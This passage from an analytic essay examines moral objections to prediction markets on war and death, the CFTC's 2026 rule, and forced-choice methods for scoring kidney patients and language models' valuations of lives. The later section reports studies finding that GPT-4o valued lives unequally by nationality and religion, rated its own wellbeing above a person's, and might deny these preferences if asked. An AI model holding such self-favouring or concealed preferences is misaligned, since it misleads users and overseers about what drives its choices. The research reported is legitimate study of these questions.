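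A developer could add past prices, costs and weather to the sales data, but the data would still not show which customers felt cheated, because nobody asked them. Kahneman and colleagues showed how to ask by including the shovel's old price and the snow in their question. Without those details, "Is $20 a fair price for a shovel?" would not have revealed the norm.

Even good survey answers may go out of date. Kahneman and colleagues stress that people use a reference price because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just, and that terms they first consider unfair may become the new reference. In experiments reported in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky found that buyers used to high market prices were more likely to see high prices as fair. If software raised the price of shovels after every storm, customers might eventually stop objecting. A developer who then surveyed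 them would find that they accepted the practice, partly because the software had changed what they were used to.

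## Betting on war and death

People can come to accept trades they once condemned, such as life insurance. The customer pays a premium each year, and the insurer pays his family a large sum if he dies. Most people now consider this prudent, but in the eighteenth century many saw it as a wager on death, and several European countries banned it.

### How life insurance became respectable

The early critics had a point, because some policies were wagers. Londoners could insure the life of a stranger, and speculators took out policies on politicians and even on King George II while he was at war. In 1774 Parliament stopped this by requiring an insurable interest, meaning the buyer must stand to lose something if the insured person dies.

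Suppose a life insurance policy pays £1,000. A wife who relies on her husband for £100 a year, and would have received it for another 20 years, would lose £2,000 in income if he died, so even with the payout she would be £1,000 poorer. A stranger with the same policy on the husband's life would gain £1,000, less the premiums. The law allows the wife's policy but forbids the stranger's, which removes a motive for murder as well as a form of gambling.

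This let insurers distinguish life insurance from a bet, but it was probably not enough to make it respectable. In *Morals and Markets* (1979), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer describes how life insurance was legal in the United States but sold poorly until the 1840s, then grew quickly. Religious critics thought it showed too little trust in God, and others recoiled from putting a price on a life. Insurers and sympathetic clergymen replied that a good father had a duty to provide for his family after his death. Zelizer argues that economic changes can't fully explain the growth, and that people had also come to see the payment differently.

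The US Supreme Court later loosened the requirement in *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911). John Burchard, who needed money for an operation, had sold his policy to his doctor for $100 and a promise to pay the premiums. After Burchard died, his estate claimed the payout because the doctor had no insurable interest. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed that insuring a stranger gives the buyer a "sinister counter interest" in the death. But he ruled for the doctor, because Burchard had bought the policy honestly and could sell it like other property. An investor may therefore buy a stranger's policy second-hand and profit from an early death, as some did with policies bought from men dying of AIDS.

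### The terrorism market of 2003

The Policy Analysis Market, unlike life insurance, had no time to gain public acceptance. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned to let traders bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. A few sample contracts on the project's website concerned events such as the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. On 28 July 2003 two senators denounced the plan, and one of them, Ron Wyden, called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded.

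Robin Hanson, an economist who helped to design the market, argued that the samples misrepresented it, since most of the planned contracts were about the stability of whole countries. He later scored several hundred press articles and found that the better-informed ones tended to be more favourable. He had an interest in that result, and reporters who learned the details may have been sympathetic from the start. Still, his finding resembles the survey on emergency prices, in which an explanation of the benefits changed many people's minds. The Pentagon also cancelled the market so quickly that we don't know how many Americans objected. It was responding to outrage from politicians and commentators, who may not have spoken for the public.

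### How trades become a probability

DARPA wanted the market for the forecasts it would produce. An event contract usually pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 30 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 40 percent chance, she expects to make 10 cents on each contract she buys. A trader who puts the chance at 20 percent expects to gain by selling. Their trades move the price until nobody wants to buy or sell more.

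A simple model gives the price at which this happens. Suppose each trader bets so as to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth, a standard way to describe someone who wants to grow richer without risking ruin. If she has wealth *w* and believes the event has probability *q*, then at price *p* she wants to hold this many contracts:

$$x = \frac{w\,(q - p)}{p\,(1 - p)}$$

A negative number means that she sells. Every contract has a buyer and a seller, so the holdings of all traders must add up to zero. That gives

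$$p = \frac{\sum_i w_i q_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If two traders with $1,000 each put the chance of an air strike at 20 and 30 percent, and a third with $2,000 puts it at 60 percent, the price will be 42.5 cents. Weighting the three equally would give about 37 cents.

Defenders of these markets argue that the weighting improves over time, because people who are often wrong lose money and people who know something have a reason to trade on it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures exchanges, similarly argues in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) that prices can absorb news quickly and that event contracts let people insure against risks that no other financial product covers. For example, a shipping company that would lose $10 million if a war closed a strait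 could buy contracts that pay out if war begins.

The evidence that market prices give useful forecasts is weaker for war than for other subjects. One study the CFTC cites, by economists writing for the Federal Reserve, is about contracts on the economy. Thousands of people can study inflation from public data, whereas the few who know when an air strike will happen are usually sworn to secrecy. A price may forecast the strike accurately because one of them has traded on that knowledge.

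### The bets of 2026

Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC. Most of the public argument about betting on war and death began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Press reports found that traders had put more than half a billion dollars into contracts on the timing of the strikes at Polymarket, whose main exchange operates offshore. Analysts identified six accounts that together had made about $1 million. The accounts' good timing does not prove that their owners had inside knowledge, but earlier that month Israeli prosecutors had charged a reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on military operations.

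The attack also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange, had a market on whether he would leave office, with more than $50 million in trades. Many people holding "yes" contracts expected $1 for each. But under Kalshi's rules, if he left office only because he died, the exchange would settle the contracts at the last price before his death. The company said it did not want people to profit from death.

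This rule affects the forecast as well as the payout. Suppose Khamenei had a 5 percent chance of leaving office alive, a 20 percent chance of dying in office and a 75 percent chance of staying. An ordinary contract on his departure would be worth 25 cents. Under Kalshi's rule, a death gives the holder back roughly what the contract was already worth. If *a* is the chance that he leaves alive and *d* the chance that he dies, the price should satisfy

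$$p = a + d\,p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{a}{1 - d}$$

That comes to 0.05 divided by 0.8, or about 6 cents. Traders who understood the rule would have ignored the risk of death, so the price would not have reflected it. Anyone who paid 25 cents had either misread the rule or thought a resignation or a coup was much more likely than in this example. An exchange that stops people from profiting from a death therefore also loses the information that might have justified the market.

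Some traders sued Kalshi in March, arguing that it had not made the exception clear and owed them the full payout, which would have let them profit from the death. Kalshi replied that its rules had been clear, and it reimbursed fees and net losses.

That month, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Mike Levin introduced the DEATH BETS Act, which would bar CFTC-registered exchanges from listing contracts on terrorism, assassination, war or an individual's death. The ban would apply even to contracts with useful prices or honest traders.

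### When a contract "involves" war

The US Commodity Exchange Act already lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. To prohibit one, the CFTC must also determine that the contract is contrary to the public interest.

For years the agency's rules merged the two. According to the law firm Cahill, a 2011 rule banned contracts in all five categories without defining the categories or specifically requiring an analysis of the public interest. WilmerHale's *Divided CFTC Releases Gaming Event Contract Rule Proposal* (2024) notes that the ban also covered contracts that only relate to or reference one of the activities. In 2024 the agency proposed to state outright that every contract involving one of the activities was contrary to the public interest. Another law firm, Steptoe, warned in *Proposed CFTC Event Contract Rule Creates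 Uncertainty* that the proposal could stifle markets with commercial value.

The agency abandoned that proposal in February 2026. Its new chairman, Michael Selig, called the plan a "frolic into merit regulation" (CFTC, 2026), meaning that regulators had judged whether a product was worthwhile. In June the agency proposed a narrower test, and on 4 December it approved the final rule, which takes effect 60 days after official publication.

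Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that, under the final rule, a contract involves an activity only if an event within that activity determines how the contract settles. The June proposal used the same definition and illustrated it with examples.

| The contract pays if... | Does it involve a listed activity? |
|---|---|
| Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz | Yes, war or terrorism |
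| A certain volume of oil passes through the strait | No, because this measures shipping |
| Somebody kills a particular foreign head of state | Yes, assassination |
| Islamic State kills more than ten civilians in an attack in Baghdad | Yes, terrorism |
| American airports introduce stricter screening | No, because this is a lawful government decision |
| A court convicts a particular fraudster | No, because the court's judgment is lawful |

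The CFTC proposed to interpret the activities broadly. War would include fighting without a declaration of war, and assassination would include any intentional killing of a person outside the United States. A murder inside the country would count as unlawful activity. The test is narrow only in the link it requires between the activity and the payout. A trader who expects war in the strait can therefore bet that oil shipments will fall, and might earn as much as from a bet on the war itself.

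A contract on whether a leader leaves office, like the one on Khamenei, is harder to classify. By the logic of the oil example, the test doesn't cover it, because the contract settles on whether the office becomes vacant. But if the office becomes vacant because the leader was killed, and the contract pays in full, one could reasonably say that the killing determined the payout.

In the proposal, the agency also criticised two of its earlier orders against election contracts, because in them it had considered whether placing the bet was itself unlawful or a form of gaming. It reasoned that buying a contract is never an act of war, so this approach would leave the law's reference to war with no effect. The agency's reading of the statute is sensible, but it doesn't address the objection to profiting from death, because that objection is to the bet and the first half of the test concerns only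 the event.

### Weighing the public interest

If a contract involves one of the listed activities, the agency must still decide whether it is contrary to the public interest. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) lists the factors in the final rule, which the agency weighs together:

- how useful the contract is for hedging and for discovering prices
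- whether the exchange can settle it reliably
- the risk that someone will manipulate or disrupt the market
- the possible misuse of confidential information
- the pressure on the exchange's systems for enforcing its rules

The hedging factor resembles insurable interest because both consider whether buyers would otherwise suffer a loss. But the old insurance law requires each buyer to have something at stake, while the CFTC examines the contract as a whole. A few shipping companies' need for protection against a war can therefore count in favour of a contract that a million people with nothing at stake could also buy.

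FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* reports that in its June proposal, the CFTC considered contracts on terrorism, assassination and war highly likely to be contrary to the public interest. Under the final rule, the agency expects to reach that conclusion in the overwhelming majority of cases where a contract settles directly on one of these events, so the rule is in substance close to a ban.

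The procedure is much less like a flat ban, which would apply before anyone listed the contract. Here the agency has to begin a review within 10 days of the listing, and the exchange then has several chances to respond.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 | The agency must have sent its concerns in writing |
| 30 | The exchange may respond and offer changes or safeguards |
| 60 | The agency's staff may recommend a decision |
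| 70 | The exchange may respond to the recommendation |
| 90 | The commission may issue its order |

The June proposal had the same deadlines. If the agency issues no order, the contract may stay on the market, and only the exchange can request or agree to more time. The proposal would also have required the agency to support any prohibition with written findings and to justify a departure from its earlier decisions. An agency that was busy, understaffed or sympathetic to the industry could let a war contract through by doing nothing.

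Shaw (2026) made a similar complaint before the rule was final, arguing in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that industry-friendly regulators were misapplying the law and burdening themselves with needless procedure. In April, eight senators, including Jeff Merkley, had asked the agency to prohibit outright all contracts on war, military action, terrorism, elections and sports. The Pechanga Band of Indians argued that the statute already prohibited contracts on the listed activities.

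On the other side, the trading firm Susquehanna urged the CFTC to avoid blanket prohibitions, and the Coalition for Prediction Markets argued that the agency had no legal power to impose them without deciding on the public interest in each case. The wording of the law favours the coalition on that point, since under it the agency "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest. But that wording limits only what the CFTC can do by itself, and Congress could still pass a flat ban, as the DEATH BETS Act proposes. Whether it should is a separate question.

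The rule also applies only to exchanges that the CFTC regulates. The largest bets on the Iranian strikes were made on Polymarket's offshore exchange, where an American ban would have had little direct effect.

### Objections that better rules could answer

Much of the opposition to these markets is about consequences. Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the agency that bets on elections and geopolitical events were also against the public interest. Holman, in *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*, argues that contracts on terrorism, assassination and war are dangerous mainly because officials with inside information can easily abuse them and because people may manipulate the events to profit.

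An exchange can reduce insider trading by checking identities, barring officials and reporting suspicious bets. These measures make the market fairer, but they also make its prices less informative. If a colonel who knows the date of an attack buys contracts, the price becomes more accurate. He also cheats whoever sold to him and may alert the enemy.

The incentive to violence is the "sinister counter interest" that worried Holmes. If someone bought a million contracts at 30 cents each on the death of a public figure, a murder would turn his $300,000 into $1 million. An order that large would push up the price and attract attention, and an exchange could limit each trader to a few hundred dollars. Few people would start a war to win a bet, but smaller interference has already happened. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, reported that bettors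 had threatened him to make him change a story about a missile, because a Polymarket contract depended on it.

### The objection that remains

An exchange could offer a contract on how many people died in a war that has already ended. An international body keeps the count secret from everyone outside it and will publish it in a week. Traders cannot change the count, and the exchange caps bets at $10. These conditions answer the worries about insiders and violence, but some people would still think it wrong to profit from a high death toll.

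Defenders can reply that many respectable people already profit from death, including undertakers, shareholders in arms companies and traders who bought oil before a war. An objector might answer that undertakers serve the bereaved and that oil traders would be just as pleased if the price rose for another reason, while the holder of this contract gains only if people die. That distinction has some force, but people's reactions also depend heavily on how they see the payment. Life insurance also pays because somebody died, and most people stopped objecting to it once they saw it as support for a family.

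A method that treated trading volume as a measure of preference would miss this objection. Suppose 20,000 people put an average of $500 into a contract, for a total of $10 million. The total is the same whether a thousand or a hundred million others think the market should not exist, because objectors don't trade. If one of them sold contracts in protest, she would add to the volume and lower the estimated probability of the event, and nobody could distinguish her sale from one by someone who thought the event unlikely.

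Volume is a poor guide even to the objections about consequences.

| Objection | Effect on trading volume | Place in the CFTC's listed factors |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders cheat other traders | Their bets raise it, though it may fall later if others lose trust and leave | Misuse of confidential information |
| Someone could profit by causing violence | The attacker's own bets raise it | Mainly the risk of manipulation |
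| Profiting from death is wrong | None | None by name |

The agency's factors do much better on the first two objections, since they draw attention to harms that the traders might ignore or even cause. It is less clear whether they address the third. The June proposal included separate factors for terrorism, assassination and war, and a commissioner who believed that profiting from death was wrong might try to apply them on that basis, but she would have little encouragement. The CFTC wrote in the same proposal that a 90-day deadline does not allow "a wide-ranging inquiry into the public good", and Selig's remark about merit regulation suggests that he would not want one.

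Kalshi's settlement rule comes closer to treating the objection as a side constraint. It removes the profit from a death even if every trader was honest and nobody could have caused the death. The company may have adopted the rule to comply with the law rather than out of conviction, but the rule works the same way in either case.

For most contracts on war and death, the moral objector and the CFTC will reach the same decision for different reasons. This would matter if a developer used the agency's orders to teach an AI system which markets people find unacceptable. If those orders justified each refusal by the risk of manipulation or leaks, the system could learn to reject almost every bet on a massacre but still approve the $10 contract on the death toll.

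## Forced choices between lives: kidney priorities and language-model exchange rates

In a forced choice, the respondent must pick one of two options and can't refuse or call them incomparable. People who object to betting on a death toll can say so if a survey asks whether such bets should be allowed, but not if it asks only which of two such bets is better. Researchers like this format because they can easily turn the answers into scores. They have used it to work out which patients the public would put first for a kidney, and to estimate how many American lives a language model would trade for one Japanese life.

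### Questions that people resent

Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it immoral even to ask how much money their children or friendships are worth. A taboo trade-off is a comparison like this one, between something people hold sacred and something ordinary such as money.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people judge someone who makes such a comparison. In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. Depending on the version, the alternative was to save another sick child or to keep the money for the hospital's other needs. The versions also differed in what Robert chose and whether he found the decision easy or hard.

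Readers were angrier with Robert when he weighed Johnny's life against money. Even when he saved the boy, they thought less of him if he had agonised over it than if he had decided at once. But when he chose between two children, they respected him more if he took his time. People who had thought about taboo trade-offs also tried to reaffirm their own values afterwards, which the researchers call moral cleansing. An adviser who carefully calculates the dollar value of a child's life may therefore offend people even if the answer is generous.

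The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied a related idea, the protected value, in 1997. They argued that these values come more from rules about what a person may do than from concern about the results. If so, someone who thinks it wrong to destroy a species may think destroying one is about as wrong as destroying five. This insensitivity to quantity conflicts with the usual way of calculating exchange rates, which assumes that numbers count.

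People often state protected values more absolutely than they hold them. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people to think of counterexamples to their protected values, which led some to relax them. When two protected values conflicted, people resolved the conflict much as they resolved conflicts between other values. The blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* describes surveys in which 90 percent of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoptions. The researchers then asked respondents for their reasons and changed the proposals to see whether the opposition was more than gut aversion.

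A developer should therefore not treat every "never" as final. But these studies tested people's values with follow-up questions only after letting people state them, which a forced choice does not allow.

### From public opinion to kidney priorities

Kidney exchanges regularly have to choose between patients. If one couple can swap kidneys with either of two other couples but not both, one patient will miss out. Ordinary matching software may choose either couple, depending on its technical details.

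Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to break such ties according to public opinion. They first asked 100 people recruited online to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants listed age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had given age as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. The researchers kept these three attributes and dropped less popular ones, such as whether the patient had dependants.

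They then gave each attribute two values, which produced eight imaginary patients and 28 possible pairs. In a new group of 289 people, each person judged every pair, choosing which patient should receive the only kidney. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to calculate a score for each patient from these 8,092 answers.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | How often people chose this patient | Score |
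|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
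| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Finally, they changed the matching software. It still finds the largest possible number of transplants first. If several sets of matches reach that number, it now picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient, because nobody in the survey had compared saving one patient with saving two.

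In five-year simulations, the old and new software each matched about 62 percent of patients. But the new software matched patients at the top of the table nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. The difference mostly affected patients who were already hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

The scores show what share of people would choose one patient over another, not how much more one life matters than another. The top patient's score is more than four times the second's, which means that about 81 percent of people would choose the first. Freedman and colleagues also caution against reading the scores as the relative value of lives, and found that replacing them with evenly spaced scores in the same order hardly changed who got a kidney.

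By these scores, about 70 percent of people would choose a young light drinker who has had cancer over a young heavy drinker who hasn't. But in a tie between just these two, the software chooses the light drinker every time. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises the method because using a single set of scores makes the software always favour the same type of patient in such ties, even though the public is divided.

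The survey also left out several possible answers. A respondent who thought age should not count still had to choose between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who were otherwise identical. She could not ask for a lottery or for the kidney to go to whoever had waited longest. None of the 28 pairs tested whether a patient should be able to pay for priority. The software does not let anyone pay, but that rule came from outside the survey. If the researchers had made payment a fourth attribute, the same method would have given it a score that youth or good health could offset, rather than producing a rule against paying.

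Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and advise against using their scores in a real exchange. They want patients, donors and surgeons involved first. The American exchange already gave some patients priority, using weights that a committee had set through a process the researchers call opaque and ad hoc.

### Asking the same person again

Anyone who relies on scores like these assumes that people would give the same answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by repeating some kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. One study had 30 participants and the other 82. In controversial cases, between 10 and 18 percent of a typical person's answers differed from their most common answer to the same case. In the second study's easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed, the figure was 1 percent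 or less.

Someone who tossed a coin every time would score around 40 percent on this measure, so most people had views about the hard cases. But those views were least stable where the public was most divided, which is also where a scoring system would have the most influence.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. In it, 404 people changed their answers to repeated cases between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. More than 1,400 people had started the study, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left. The researchers also built a statistical model of each person's choices in each session, and models of the same person differed more as the time between sessions grew.

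Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others seemed to vary at random. A developer should probably respect a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but can't tell which is which from the choices alone.

Interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) show how a person's judgement can change. One participant said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then found herself using them as a sign of quality of life. Four participants said they needed more information before they could decide firmly, but a forced-choice survey would have required them to choose anyway.

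### Language models and the same patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put questions from these human studies to nine language models, all now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

The models made the same choices as people in easy cases. They also ranked the same two patients highest and the same two lowest among Freedman's eight. In ranking the other four, many models put light drinking ahead of youth, while people did the reverse. Some models decided by one attribute regardless of the others. Both DeepSeek models, for example, always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose an older one if the younger was a heavy drinker with cancer.

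The models' choices also varied much less than people's. In a set of 14 cases, people went against the majority 17 percent of the time, while the eight models in that comparison went against their own usual choice between 0.2 and 6 percent of the time. One model answering 60 times should vary less than a crowd. But if many hospitals took advice from the same model, a patient passed over in a close case at one hospital would probably be passed over at all of them.

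The researchers then added the option to flip a coin. People used it fairly evenly across the cases, while the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often among the models, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

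Training on human answers helped somewhat. The researchers took 30 decisions from each of 132 people and trained four smaller models to predict each person's next 10. When a coin flip was an option, the best model's accuracy rose from 45 to 66 percent. The trained models also began to choose the coin, but usually not in the cases where people had. More than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

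### How many lives for one life

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models have values of their own, rather than asking them to stand in for people as Dickerson and colleagues did. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and various sizes of Llama and Qwen, on 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They described two outcomes at a time and asked the model which it would prefer, telling it to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first.

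They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ, and the probability that outcome *x* beats outcome *y* is

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability, which is 50 percent when the gap is zero and approaches 100 percent as the gap grows. The researchers call a model's preferences coherent if one set of utilities predicts choices they left out of the fit. Larger models were more coherent by this test.

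To compare lives, they asked about different numbers of people in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Here *N* is the number of lives, *a* measures how much extra lives add, and *b* is the utility of a single life. The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000.

Suppose the fit gives two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland, the same *a* of 0.5, but a *b* of 1.2 for Northland and 0.4 for Southland. Ten lives in Northland then have a utility of 0.5 × 2.30 + 1.2, or 2.35. For Southland to reach 2.35, ln *N* must be 3.9, so *N* is about 50. The exchange rate is therefore five Southland lives for one Northland life. When *a* is the same for both countries, the general formula is

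$$\text{rate} = \exp\left(\frac{b_{\text{North}} - b_{\text{South}}}{a}\right)$$

With this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

The formula can turn a small bias into an extreme exchange rate when a respondent gives little weight to the number of lives. In the example, *b* differs by 0.8 between the countries. If the two spreads make the denominator in the first formula equal to 1, the model chooses Northland 79 percent of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. If *a* falls to 0.2, so that the model gives less weight to the number of lives, that percentage stays the same but the exchange rate rises from 5 to 55. Someone who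 thinks it wrong to count lives, but who leans slightly towards one country when forced to choose, would appear to value its people almost infinitely more. Mazeika and colleagues drop cases where the curve fits badly, but a nearly flat curve can fit this person's answers well.

### What later tests found

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on superficial details. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put long passages of computer code before the questions. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. But none of these checks included an option to decline the comparison.

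In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that option.

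This is strong evidence that the format helped produce the ranking, but it does not prove that GPT-4o was unbiased. Developers may have trained it to give neutral answers when a question is obviously about nationality, and a bias could still affect its decisions elsewhere. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. A neutral option does not always have this effect, since the models in the kidney study rarely used theirs. They may have treated the task of allocating a kidney as requiring them to pick someone, whereas answering "no preference" between two nationalities just means treating them as equal.

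If the rankings reflect something like goals, they should affect what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced choices and found coherent rankings, which correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices not used to fit them. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and promised that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving lives in a country the model had ranked high or in one it had ranked low.

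The promised outcome made no clear difference to the quality of the work. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51 percent of the time. When the researchers urged a model to try hard, judges preferred the result 77 percent of the time, so the models could have done better work. The exchange rates may therefore be weak evidence of what motivates a model. They could still matter when a model gives advice, and Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations.

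Other researchers have questioned whether models' judgements are consistent enough for a single utility to represent them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concluded that one stable utility in dollars could not reproduce the trade-offs that models report on a user's behalf. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave 39 models five moral questions 161 times, each time with a different set of permitted answers. Seven models passed a consistency test and 32 failed. Random answers would pass the test 5 percent of the time, so we would expect about two models to pass by chance.

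Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They showed five models pairs of wrongs and asked which was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for other people's bodies. They checked whether the choices were transitive, as any ranking must be: if cruelty is worse than disloyalty and disloyalty is worse than disrespect, cruelty must be worse than disrespect. Each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices, one set for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders.

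| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The model's more likely choices fit a single ranking | 36 |
| The model follows a single ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair | 8 |
| The choices could come from a mixture of several rankings | 13 |

GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets that passed the strictest test. Thirty-six sets passed the easiest test, so the models' choices had some structure. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 tries. But the structure was fragile, because in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking or whether there was one.

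Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, as many studies do. Four of the five models now appeared to rank wrongs consistently, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. But the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets.

This weakens the evidence for the exchange rates, because they also depend on averages over different orders and wordings. It doesn't refute them, because Mazeika and colleagues averaged answers about the same pair of outcomes, while Wasson and colleagues combined different examples of each principle. Wasson and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning and read only the probabilities of the first word or number in the reply. Models that reason before answering might be more consistent.

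### How a refusal becomes a number

Suppose a hospital asks 100 people whether a kidney should go to a 30-year-old or an otherwise identical 70-year-old. Sixty would choose the younger patient and ten the older. The other 30 think it is wrong to rank patients by age and would like to refuse. The table shows the results if those 30 have to choose, with the gap between scores calculated as for the horse-meat vote.

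| What the 30 objectors do | Younger | Older | Gap between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the older patient in protest | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Split evenly because they pick at random | 75 | 25 | 1.10 |
| All choose the younger patient because they think doctors would | 90 | 10 | 2.20 |

The objectors have the same view in every row, yet the measured preference for youth varies more than fivefold. The hospital could not tell from any of these results that almost a third of the respondents rejected the comparison. If the survey had let them refuse, it would have recorded 30 refusals and a six-to-one preference for the younger patient among the rest.

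The same thing can happen with a single respondent who answers many times. If she picks at random whenever she would like to refuse, the two options are assigned equal utilities or a large spread, so her refusal looks like noise. If she chooses by some minor feature because she has to answer, the estimated utilities imply an exchange rate based on that feature. Some choice models add a separate term for taboo options, but it is hard to estimate from ordinary forced-choice data.

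Mazeika and colleagues noticed that some models always answered "A" to certain questions, whichever outcome came first. They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and they average over both orders, which gives a 50–50 split. That is a sensible way to record indifference, but a respondent who rejects the comparison could produce the same split.

A follow-up question can help to distinguish indifference between two options from a reluctance to compare them. Suppose a respondent is split evenly between saving 10 lives in Northland and 10 in Southland. If she is indifferent, she should choose Northland when one more life can be saved there. If she is still split between 11 lives and 10, and perhaps even between 15 and 10, she probably does not think of the two groups as amounts on one scale. A researcher could learn the same thing sooner by including "I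 would not compare these" among the answers.

### Someone still gets the kidney

Defenders of forced choices can reply that someone still has to decide, even if we refuse to choose. A hospital with one kidney and two patients has to give it to somebody. A health service that pays for treatments at $50,000 per year of life saved but rejects those that cost $200,000 has put a value on a year of life, even if its managers would hate to state it. Stating it may also be better, because if one department spends $200,000 to save a year of life while another turns down a treatment that would do so for $50,000, moving the money would save more years of life.

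This reply is persuasive when someone has to act and has only two options. It also fits the experiment with Robert, whom people respected for thinking hard about which child to save. But a hospital with one kidney often has more than two options. It can decide by coin toss or waiting time without judging whose life is worth more. An observer could record the coin toss as a tie, but the hospital might still toss the coin if one patient was expected to live slightly longer.

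An exchange rate also implies more than a decision shows. The health service's choices show only that it values a year of life at between $50,000 and $200,000 for those treatments and with that budget, not what it would accept in return for letting a patient die who could have lived.

Many forced choices are also about decisions that nobody has to make. When a researcher asks GPT-4o whether it would prefer to save people in Nigeria or the United States, no rescue depends on the answer, and "I have no preference" would be a good one. Similarly, a hospital has to decide who gets a kidney, but it can refuse to let patients buy priority on the waiting list.

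## Whether objections to other people's trades should count

A rule against buying priority on the kidney waiting list prevents trades between patients who want to pay and hospitals that could use the money. Most of the rule's supporters will never need a kidney, so they are objecting to a trade between strangers. Several philosophers and economists have argued that a fair method of adding up preferences should give such objections little or no weight.

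### The case for leaving them out

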